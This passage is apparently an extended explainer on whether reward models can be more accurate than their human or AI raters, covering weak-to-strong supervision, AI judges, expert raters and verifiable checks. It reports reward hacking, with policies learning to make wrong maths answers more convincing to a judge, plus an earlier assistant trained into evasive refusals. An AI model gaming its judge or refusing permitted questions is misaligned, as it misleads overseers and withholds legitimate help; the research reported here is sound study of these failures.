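Researchers can test whether a reward model can be right where its raters are wrong by using a small language model as the rater. They pick questions with known answers, count the small model's mistakes, and check how many of them a larger model repeats after training on the small model's judgments. The larger model usually repeats many but is still more accurate than the small one.

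### A weak supervisor and a strong student

The method comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the advanced AI. The experiment has three steps.

1. Train a small model on half of the data, using correct labels. This model is the *weak supervisor*. It then labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
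2. Train a large model on the supervisor's labels alone. This model is the *strong student*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

When the student turns out more accurate than its supervisor, the researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

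PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

In one of their tests, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that named the object correctly in 56.6% of photographs. The student was a network that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. It got 64.2% right after training on AlexNet's labels, and 74.9% when trained on correct labels instead. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

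Most experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was close to their size, and almost none of it when the supervisor was tiny.

### The results for reward models

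Students did worst at learning to be a reward model for ChatGPT, the task that matters most here. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was close to their own size.

The training curves suggest why. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. It was learning to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, as the argument from the loss implies. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

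In these experiments, students' agreement with their supervisors often exceeded the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors. But larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, on reward modelling as well as on the other tasks. On the language tasks, where the researchers looked at the supervisor's mistakes separately, larger students copied fewer of them. This is surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives.

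Changing the loss can reduce the copying. For the largest students on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's label with a weighted average of that label (25%) and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no (75%). Suppose the supervisor gives a true claim a 30% chance of being true, while the student leans towards "true", which rounds to 1. The training target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student no longer learns the mistake. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

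For reward models, the researchers got better results with a different change, training the student to predict the text of the prompts and outputs, good and bad alike, before it saw any of the supervisor's labels. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this brought the PGR to 30–40%. The extra training contained no judgments of quality, so it probably helped by making the relevant features easier for the student to use.

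Burns and colleagues scored this task by treating a human rater's choice between two outputs as the correct label. A student that beat its supervisor, a small model, was therefore better at predicting what people prefer. The student had improved on its own rater's judgments only by coming closer to what other raters approve of.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with smaller public models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and the supervisors at 79.2%. After learning from the supervisors, the students reached 82.5%, surpassing them. When trained on correct labels instead, the students reached 86.3%.

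The usual explanation is that the student already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the supervisor's labels only show it what the task is. To test this, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same large student model got right when trained on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisors' labels answered 71.9% of these questions correctly.

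Goel and colleagues then looked at the reverse case, where the supervisor was right and the large model was wrong even after training on correct labels. Students got 42.2% of these right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of the same model don't make identical mistakes. Still, students seem to combine their existing knowledge with the supervisor's.

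If so, students should gain most when they and their supervisors make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between the models' similarity and the student's gain, though it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in the models' accuracy. For a reward model trained by people, this suggests that pretraining helps most on questions where the model doesn't share the raters' misconceptions. Pretraining can't correct a false belief about a medicine if most of the training text repeats it.

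### Does the advantage carry over to new data?

In these experiments the test questions resembled the training questions. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one public dataset of comparisons and tested them on others. In one case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an eight-billion-parameter one on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair the same way as the dataset's own raters.

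| Model | HelpSteer3 (training dataset) | Anthropic Helpful (new dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Strong student | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Strong model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels | 79.3% | 61.0% |

On HelpSteer3 the student recovered 32% of the gap. On the new dataset it still beat its supervisor, but both were only slightly better than chance.

Across two families of models and six datasets, ordinary students beat their supervisors on the training dataset in 9 of 12 cases and on new datasets in 22 of 24. In one of the failures, a Qwen student scored 72.7% on HelpSteer3, while its supervisor scored 75.7%. PGR can be misleading when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 0.8 points when the ceiling was only 0.1 points above the supervisor, which gives a PGR of about 1,000%.

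On new datasets, the students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than strong models trained on those datasets' own labels. Le and colleagues calculated that 5.2 of those points would have remained even if the students had learned from the original human labels, so only 1.2 points can be attributed to the weak supervisor.

Part of the larger loss may come from differences between raters rather than a failure of the reward model. Crowdworkers supplied the preferences in Anthropic Helpful, while GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback, another of the datasets. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are also about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. If the two groups of raters wanted different things from an answer, even a reward model that had perfectly learned what one group valued would seem inaccurate when measured against the other group's judgments.

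Le and colleagues also tried penalising the student when its internal states drifted too far from those of the original pretrained model. In the Llama example, accuracy rose to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, about as accurate on the new data as the model trained on human labels. The penalty didn't help everywhere, and one Qwen student stayed below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. But the result supports the idea that much of a student's advantage over its supervisor exists before training, and that training on the supervisor's labels can damage it.

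### When the training labels are right

If copied mistakes were the only problem, a developer could avoid them by training the reward model only on pairs that raters can judge reliably. The question-answering AI in Christiano's essay is meant to work this way, learning from questions that people can answer and then answering harder ones. Researchers call success on the harder questions *easy-to-hard generalisation*.

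Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging case. They trained a reward model based on LLaMA-30B, a Meta language model, on easy versions of the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests. It judged much harder versions with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This was one of 69 tests in which the training pairs differed from the test pairs in subject, difficulty, language or some other respect. In another, a reward model trained only on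 answers to programming problems picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether reward models learn what it means to follow an instruction well, using pairs of answers in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, but the prompt also mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the higher score to the answer that broke the instruction. They also tended to score a correct answer above a wrong one when the instruction was explicitly to give a wrong answer.

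The money here goes to whoever writes the answer, unlike the bribe in Christiano's example, so a rater has no reason to approve of the capitals. The reward model seems to have given higher scores to what a person in an internet text would do when offered $100.

Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a crude rule that picks whichever answer the pretrained language model predicts better. Across the tests, the reward model's choices matched the rule's on 70% of pairs and the correct label on only 66%. The reward model may not have been using predictability itself, because its choices didn't match the rule's much more often when the rule had worked well on the training data. The researchers suggest that models more readily learn features that are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable manner, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

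The 15 hardest tests make up the GENIES benchmark. Clymer and colleagues scored each training method by how much its accuracy exceeded the crude rule's, as a percentage of the accuracy the model could reach after training on the test subject itself. A perfect method would score about 48%. Ordinary training scored 4%. The best method, which finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates good answers from bad ones, scored 12%. When training and test pairs were of the same kind, ordinary training was more accurate than this method, at 94% to 86%, so accuracy on familiar pairs is a poor guide to which method will work better on new ones. Even the best method was about as accurate as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 tests.

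The training labels in these tests were mostly correct, so the reward model had few rater errors to copy. It went wrong because several properties fitted the labels equally well and it learned the wrong one.

### A reward model trained without raters

If a language model already has a good idea of quality from pretraining, it might not need raters at all. *Unsupervised elicitation* means drawing out such an ability without any outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by having a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. They score a complete set of labels by

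U = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. For instance, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty" can't both be true. If the model marks the first as true, it will also expect "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests" to be true, because the two fit a single idea of harmlessness.

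The search starts with a handful of random labels. At each step the model labels one more example, or relabels an old one, and repairs any contradictions. The method keeps the change if the score goes up, and occasionally if it goes down, so it doesn't get stuck early on.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a dataset of paired answers from an AI assistant. They scored each model by how often it agreed with the majority of four people. A Llama model trained on its own labels agreed 68.0% of the time, and the same model trained on crowdworkers' labels, with one person judging each pair, agreed 65.5% of the time. The difference is small, but it suggests that the crowdworkers' labels were a worse guide to what most people prefer than the model's own labels.

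Better human labels changed the result. Wen and colleagues trained two reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 5,000 comparisons each. One used the model's own labels, and the other used human labels that Anthropic had collected to the standard of its commercial products. The human-trained reward model did better on average on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It scored 66% on two difficult parts of the test, one on conversation and one on mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to guessing. Good raters can evidently supply something that the method doesn't draw out of the pretrained model. With only 512 human labels, however, the human-trained reward model fell behind.

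The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants equally on average. It scored the one trained without raters' labels higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores could reflect the scoring model's own biases.

The method fails when the preference is arbitrary. Wen and colleagues invented a rater who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and the model predicted this rater's choices no better than chance. A model could learn such a preference only from the rater's own choices.

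The model did best on a question of fact. The researchers gave it pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. People got 60% right. After training on its own labels, the model got about 80% right, as many as when it was trained on the correct answers. This is clear evidence that a pretrained model can judge some things better than people can, and that training can bring out this ability without anyone supplying the answers. Because the training data contained no mistaken labels from people, the result doesn't show what effect such labels would have.

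### Whose answers count as correct?

Most of these studies measure accuracy against labels that somebody chose, so "better than its raters" can mean quite different things.

| Experiment | Source of the training labels | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess puzzles | A small model | The best move |
| Burns and colleagues, reward models | A small model | A human rater's choice |
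| Le and colleagues, reward models | A small reward model | The choice of each dataset's raters, human or AI |
| Wen and colleagues, Alpaca | The model itself | The majority of four people |
| Wen and colleagues, blog posts | The model itself | What the authors said about themselves |

Only the chess puzzles and the blog posts have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion of an output, and neither experiment trained a reward model in the usual sense. In the other three experiments, a model could get a perfect score by predicting human approval. A later study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), has the same difficulty. It used the method of fitting labels together on moral questions, and found that models trained on their own labels often did as well as models trained on human ones. But one of its two main tests is a collection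 of crowdworkers' judgments, which its creators describe as a record of what people think, not a standard of what is right.

Another objection is that small models may be poor stand-ins for human raters. A small model makes mistakes mainly because it lacks ability, and those mistakes may follow no pattern that a larger model can easily detect. Human mistakes often do follow a pattern, as when crowdworkers overlook errors in confident prose. A large language model is also trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it can predict people more easily than it can predict small models. Burns and colleagues warn that these differences may make their results look too good.

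An extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Another test compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places. Students learned the errors much faster when they were all on the longest questions than when they came from a small model. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

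Human raters fall between these cases, because their slips resemble random errors but their bias toward long, confident answers resembles the errors on long questions. The 10% that students recovered on the ChatGPT task is therefore probably too optimistic for mistakes that most raters share.

### What beating the raters proves

A reward model that only predicts its raters' typical verdict can still be right more often than any one of them, because random slips average out over many raters. To show that it does more than predict that verdict, a reward model has to be right more often than the verdict is.

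A small model that supervises a larger one gives only one verdict on each pair, so this problem doesn't arise. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, it must have learned more than what the supervisor approves of. Random errors in copying the supervisor can't explain the improvement either. In the Llama example, the supervisor was right on 74.0% of pairs. If the student had differed from it on a random 10% of pairs, it would have lost 7.4 points of accuracy where the supervisor was right and gained 2.6 where it was wrong, making it 4.8 points less accurate overall. Instead, it was 1.7 points more accurate. If it did differ on 10% of pairs, it must have been right on about 59% of those, which requires information about the right answer that the supervisor's verdicts on those pairs didn't contain.

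This refutes the claim that a reward model can only learn its raters' approval. But on the same assumption, the student corrected only 5.9 points of the supervisor's errors and repeated the other 20.1, more than three quarters of the total. A reward model can therefore judge better than its raters on average and still agree with them in most of the cases where they are wrong.

In that example, a small model was the supervisor, and people's choices counted as the right answers. None of these experiments is a direct test, which would involve training a reward model on human comparisons and then giving it new pairs, like the one about Marie Curie, where most of those same people prefer a demonstrably false answer.

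## Do expert raters or AI judges change what is tracked?

In the earlier example of a hidden mistake, 30% of raters spotted the error and the wrong output won 56% of the votes. Suppose the developer hires specialists, and 80% of them spot it. If the 20% who miss it still prefer the wrong but more attractive output four times out of five, that output's share falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The best-fitting reward model then scores the correct output higher by ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66.

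The reward model ranks this pair correctly because most of its raters did, so a model that only predicted approval would also rank it correctly. An answer with a subtler mistake that only 20% of the specialists spot would still win 64% of their votes. Expertise makes cases where approval and correctness conflict rarer, but the labels are still rater judgments.

Making conflict cases rarer may still change what the network learns. Fitting rare mistakes in the judgments reduces the training loss only slightly, so pretraining has more influence over how the network later scores similar pairs.

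### Choosing, paying and equipping raters

Developers mean different things by "expert rater." For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, raters of science and mathematics answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five people judged each pair independently. The code raters also had to consider whether a program was sufficiently commented and followed an established style, so even a specialist's choice between two programs reflects other qualities as well as correctness.

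What raters can check also depends on their time and sources. Contractors comparing answers from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, had a 17-page manual and the citations the system supplied, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Ten minutes is long enough to check a date, but probably not a chain of medical claims.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for reward models that handle both images and text. The researchers offered $250 an hour to specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects to help build it. Many of the questions had known answers, so the researchers could pair an output that reached the right answer with one that didn't before the specialists read the reasoning. The team discarded 40% of these samples because the reasoning behind the right answer was flawed, although a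 rater who looked only at the final answer would have approved of those outputs.

The most direct test of whether expertise matters would be to have specialists and crowdworkers judge the same pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models on questions with known answers. None of the studies described here does this. The MultiPref dataset has some of what this test needs, with 227 crowdworkers of differing expertise and four judgments per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to study agreement between raters instead. Training a reward model with information about how strongly raters agreed on each pair raised its accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points. A method that relies on agreement will also reinforce any mistake that most raters share.

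### The same people with better tools

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, though they varied the raters' tools, not their expertise. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained an existing reward model on each set. The table shows the average score across several standard tests after training on each set.

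| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two outputs | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, since reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Checked judgments added much more to what the reward model had already learned than unaided judgments did.

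The average doesn't measure correctness alone, because some of the tests measure agreement with people's preferences. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the search engine from that of the AI assistants, so the assistants may have produced some of the improvement attributed to people.

The researchers then had language models label new pairs, showing them similar pairs that the annotators had already judged. They also looked for more pairs like the ones the reward model got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs, and an automatic stage extended the collection to 26 million. In a test of a single round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

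The team also reversed the labels on some of the pairs it had discarded and added those pairs back. The average score of its best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels, which came from public datasets, therefore seem to have favoured the output that the tests count as worse.

One of those tests, RM-Bench, includes pairs like the Curie pair, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style and a casual rater is likely to choose wrongly. An earlier Skywork reward model chose the better answer in 49.3% of these hard cases, and a new one built on a Llama model of the same size chose it in 86.5%. But nobody recorded what the Skywork annotators would have chosen on those pairs, so a model that predicted careful, well-equipped raters might do equally well. Better labels also didn't remove every such error. The model that gave higher rewards to made-up details in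 the search for biases described earlier was an eight-billion-parameter model from this family.

Before labelling, the researchers tagged each pair by how objective and how controversial the choice was. They cite other research in which reward models kept improving with more comparisons on objective questions but not with more on subjective ones. This is probably because labels on an objective question depend on the same fact and so reinforce each other, while labels on a subjective question depend on raters' differing tastes.

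On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the new Llama-based reward model scored higher on knowledge questions than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest setting (76.6% against 67.5%). It scored lower on reasoning (75.5% against 89.8%) and code (78.6% against 100%). A reward model with a scalar head can't work through a problem in writing before it scores, and good labels don't enable the network to do a calculation that is beyond it.

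### Mistakes that experts share

Specialists in a field have often read the same textbooks, so their errors aren't independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. For example, expert physicians once approved of bloodletting. If a reward model had been trained on their judgments, adding more of these physicians would have made it more confident without correcting the error.

Quality control can hide these errors. For general questions, Yasunaga and colleagues dropped examples on which their three annotators all disagreed, which is sensible for a test that needs clear answers. But such a rule removes the pairs that divide experts and keeps those on which they are unanimously wrong. Coyne considers agreement between raters a reasonable check when their judgments are evidence about a fact, because people observing the same fact should converge. However, raters can also agree because they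 learned the same falsehood.

Experts also belong to schools of thought. Two economists may recommend opposite responses to inflation, and lawyers may weigh the same precedents differently. If 60% of the specialists a developer hires belong to one school, the reward model learns to score that school's answer 0.41 higher. A different recruiting firm might have supplied a majority from the other school, and the model would then have favored that school's answer instead.

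Raters are most limited when an output exceeds their skill. A programmer can review a short function but may miss a flaw in a system with 50,000 lines of code, and a specialist who can't follow a proof has to judge it by how careful its author seems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists, as one of the assumptions behind RLHF, that raters recognise good performance when they see it. It presents AI feedback as one way to extend training to harder tasks.

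### How an AI judge replaces the rater

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a language model supplies the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which Anthropic used to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The "constitution" is a short list of written principles. The assistant first criticised and revised its own responses, and the procedure then went as follows.

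1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt, often one designed to elicit something harmful.
2. Another language model, the judge, receives the conversation, both responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle tells it to pick the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as its answer and rescale them to add up to 1.
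4. A reward model trains on these probabilities, and the assistant then trains against the reward model as in RLHF.

Human raters still had a large part in the result, because the reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

The third step gives the reward model a probability for every pair, which human data rarely provides. If the judge assigns 70% to response A, the best-fitting gap is again 0.85. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than yes-or-no ones. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the best-fitting gap on any pair to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

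Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded refusals to engage with sensitive questions, so the assistant learned to refuse. The researchers saw this as an error, which the AI labels avoided. But the comparison favours the new method, because the crowdworkers who evaluated the assistants had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The people who supplied the older training labels had no such instruction, and might have chosen differently with one.

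With too much training, the new assistant became harsh, or told almost everyone who sent a harmful prompt that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested the substitution more widely and found that AI and human labels led to comparable results on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The method could improve on an assistant trained only on examples even when the judge was the same model as the initial policy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), however, reports that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from using a judge much stronger than the model being trained. These findings are compatible if a strong judge provides most of the benefit but isn't necessary.

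In the same study, using the AI judge's scores directly as the reward worked better than training a reward model on the judge's preferences. So a reward model can fail to capture some of an AI judge's judgments, just as it can with human judgments.

### Less noise and more bias

In a textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives a rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels: human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. He estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. A developer can therefore buy at least 100 times as many AI comparisons for the same money.

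Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of response pair. Human raters are right 60% of the time on every kind, and their errors are independent. An AI judge is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth, so its labels are 90% accurate overall. With enough data, a reward model trained on the less accurate human labels would still rank all ten kinds correctly. One trained on the AI labels would get the tenth kind wrong, and adding more of those labels wouldn't correct it.

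The rule understates human bias. Crowdworkers overlook mistakes in assertive prose and often reward length, and averaging across raters removes neither bias. The rule is better read as a comparison between people and models, since a crowd of people varies more than repeated runs of one model. Lambert notes that academic studies find AI preference data about as good as human data, yet leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He adds that nobody has established where each is better.

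An AI judge's consistency can easily be mistaken for accuracy. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, cite a study of two AI judges in commercial use. Both gave nearly the same verdicts when tested again, with a reliability above 0.95, but the order of the outputs strongly affected which one they chose. A developer can deal with this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, but averaging does not remove biases that depend on the text itself.

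One of these is *self-preference*, the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own outputs. A judge that usually picks its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of three other strong models. Their measure is

self-preference = (how often the judge picks its own output) − (how often the three models pick it)

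A Qwen model with half a billion parameters favoured its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, and one with 14 billion favoured its own by 2.1. One model with 72 billion parameters slightly underrated its own answers, choosing them 52.3% of the time when the other judges chose them 54.5% of the time. Reasoning models also showed the bias, and one with 32 billion parameters favoured its own answers by 4.8 points.

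The bias also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so human ratings can't be its sole cause. Style seems to contribute, since the self-preference of a small pretrained Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when another model rewrote both answers in the same attractive style. All these figures depend on the three reference models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 test pairs and may share biases with the judges being tested.

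An AI judge's bias toward its own outputs matters most when it compares responses from different models. In the constitutional method, both responses came from the same assistant, so a general bias toward that assistant's outputs couldn't favour either one. A bias toward features of the assistant's style could still favour the response that showed them more strongly.

Judges often agree with one another, but they may be making the same mistake. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four AI judges label 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Experts had written the questions and a reference answer for each. The researchers used one judge's labels to determine which answer in each pair was better. When they rebuilt the pairs from the judges' independent labels, 91.7% kept the same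 order and 1.2% reversed.

This is much higher than the agreement human raters usually reach, but the judges had an easier task because they could compare each answer with the expert's and with the legal passages supplied, and they labelled correctness, completeness and support from the sources separately. The expert settled each legal question once, and the AI judges applied the answer to thousands of outputs. A mistake in the expert's answer would therefore affect every pair that depended on it, and the judges' agreement would not reveal the error.

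### An AI's approval in place of a person's

Arguably, AI feedback changes nothing essential, because the reward model still predicts approval, but an AI's instead of a person's. Liu and colleagues describe the substitution this way in their statistical survey, where the probability that an AI system prefers one output replaces the probability that a human does, and the rest of the training stays the same. The calculation of the population minimiser does not assume that the raters are people, so it applies equally to the AI judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

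The reply is that an AI judge applying a principle such as "choose the factually correct answer" assesses the output and has no reason to consider how a person would react. For the Curie pair, it might well identify 1911 as the year of the chemistry prize and choose the plain answer that most crowdworkers reject. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to rank correct answers first in cases where training on human approval would have taught it to rank them lower.

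But OpenAI also instructed its contractors to consider truthfulness, and telling raters what to judge doesn't determine what their verdicts depend on. So the wording of a principle isn't enough to support the reply, which needs evidence about how the judge's verdicts vary.

The wording of a principle can affect what an AI judge tracks. If the principle is explicitly about whether most people would find an output offensive, a judge that applies it well is predicting approval by simulating people. The constitutional principle about a wise and friendly person is a less obvious case, because the judge has to decide what an admirable person would say, which is neither a question about the raters' reaction nor a purely factual one.

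An AI judge is easier to test than human raters because a developer can change the principle it is given, rerun it on the same pairs and see which verdicts change. If "choose the correct answer" and "choose the answer most people would prefer" produce identical verdicts on pairs where the correct answer is not the popular one, the judge isn't distinguishing correctness from popularity. Repeating this test with people would be expensive, and they might remember their first answers.

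Lyu and Rahmani don't use the judge's overall preference to label responses. Their language model only classifies the prompt and each response, for example by whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions or whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these classifications into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is better. A refusal counts as justified if the topic is sensitive and the user wants a method or instructions. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored classifications, so it is hard to call the label the model's approval. The label can still be wrong, because the rules will call a refusal justified if the model misclassifies a harmless request as a sensitive one for instructions. Lyu and Rahmani stress that their records don't show whether the classifications are correct. The model failed to produce a usable classification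 for eight of the 200 prompts that people had also labelled, and all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm.

### Human ratings behind the judge

Human approval can also reach the reward model indirectly, because many AI judges are assistants that developers trained on human ratings. Bai and colleagues' basic judge was a pretrained language model that had learned from text alone, but their judge that reasoned in writing was an assistant trained on people's judgments of helpfulness. If those people overlooked errors in confident answers, the assistant may have learned to do the same. A reward model trained on the assistant's verdicts could then reproduce the human mistake without any human labels in its own training data.

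The pretrained judge is better evidence for the reply. Bai and colleagues gave models 438 pairs of responses designed to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Large pretrained models that reasoned before answering were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Their ability to tell the responses apart didn't come from ratings of AI outputs. But the standard was still human, since the researchers had written the pairs and decided which response was better.

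*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining on internet text leaves a model with internal representations of human values, and that a constitutional principle activates the ones relevant to a comparison. In Young's simplified linear model, the principle selects certain directions in the network's internal space. If the hypothesis is right, an AI judge draws on a much wider record of human judgment than a set of ratings provides, though that record also contains people's misconceptions.

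### Judges persuaded by wrong answers

Even a judge that assesses only the output may reward answers for being convincing rather than correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school mathematics problems, using as the reward their own verdicts on whether an answer was correct, made without seeing the right answer. As the models learned to make their mistakes more convincing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

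Zhou had restricted the models' written reasoning to keep their accuracy low. When they could reason normally, they made fewer mistakes, and the gap between accepted and correct answers was around 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate policy has a smaller maximum gap.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. This was true of models from two other families and of larger models from the same family. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. These judges had learned from different human ratings, if any, and the task was plain arithmetic, so a shared taste in prose probably doesn't explain the result. They seem to have responded to how plausible a solution looked, which is a property of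 the output but not the intended one.

A change in procedure helped far more than a stronger judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. Telling it to recompute the solution had not helped nearly as much. Under the new procedure, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge was wrong on about 7% of these problems, which caps how many wrong answers could pass. Its verdicts then depend on whether it can solve the problem, and when it can't, it will reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

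## Do checks of correctness free a reward model from approval?

Some training labels, such as whether a program passed its tests, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. The first premise of the by-construction argument, that labels record what raters approved of, is false for these labels. But the rest of the argument applies to whatever the labels record, which is now whether the output passed the check.

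### What counts as a check

The simplest check compares an output with a known answer. A solution to a maths problem might earn a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Strict matching can reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". *Cooper* (2025), a method for training a policy and a reward model together, uses a rule-based maths checker only to identify correct answers, because the checker is reliable when it accepts an answer but rejects some right ones. According to *CompassVerifier* (2025), developers who want more than string matching usually have a large language model compare the output with the reference. This brings back an AI judge, though the judge answers a much narrower question than which of two outputs is better.

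Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

Researchers sometimes use "verifiable" more loosely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of training generative reward models, in which the model earns a "verifiable reward" for matching the verdict in a preference dataset. In HelpSteer3 that verdict is a person's choice, so a model that always matches it has only predicted its raters. With just two options, a model can also match a verdict by guessing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the raters, its written reasons were flawed 26% of the time, judged by their similarity to the raters' own explanations. For one smaller reward model the figure was 44%. In one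 example, the model and the rater preferred the same account of the French Revolution. The model called both accounts accurate and praised the structure of the one it chose, while the rater had rejected the other for its historical errors. A reward model that chooses by structure will pick the false account when that one is better organised.

### From a check to a reward model

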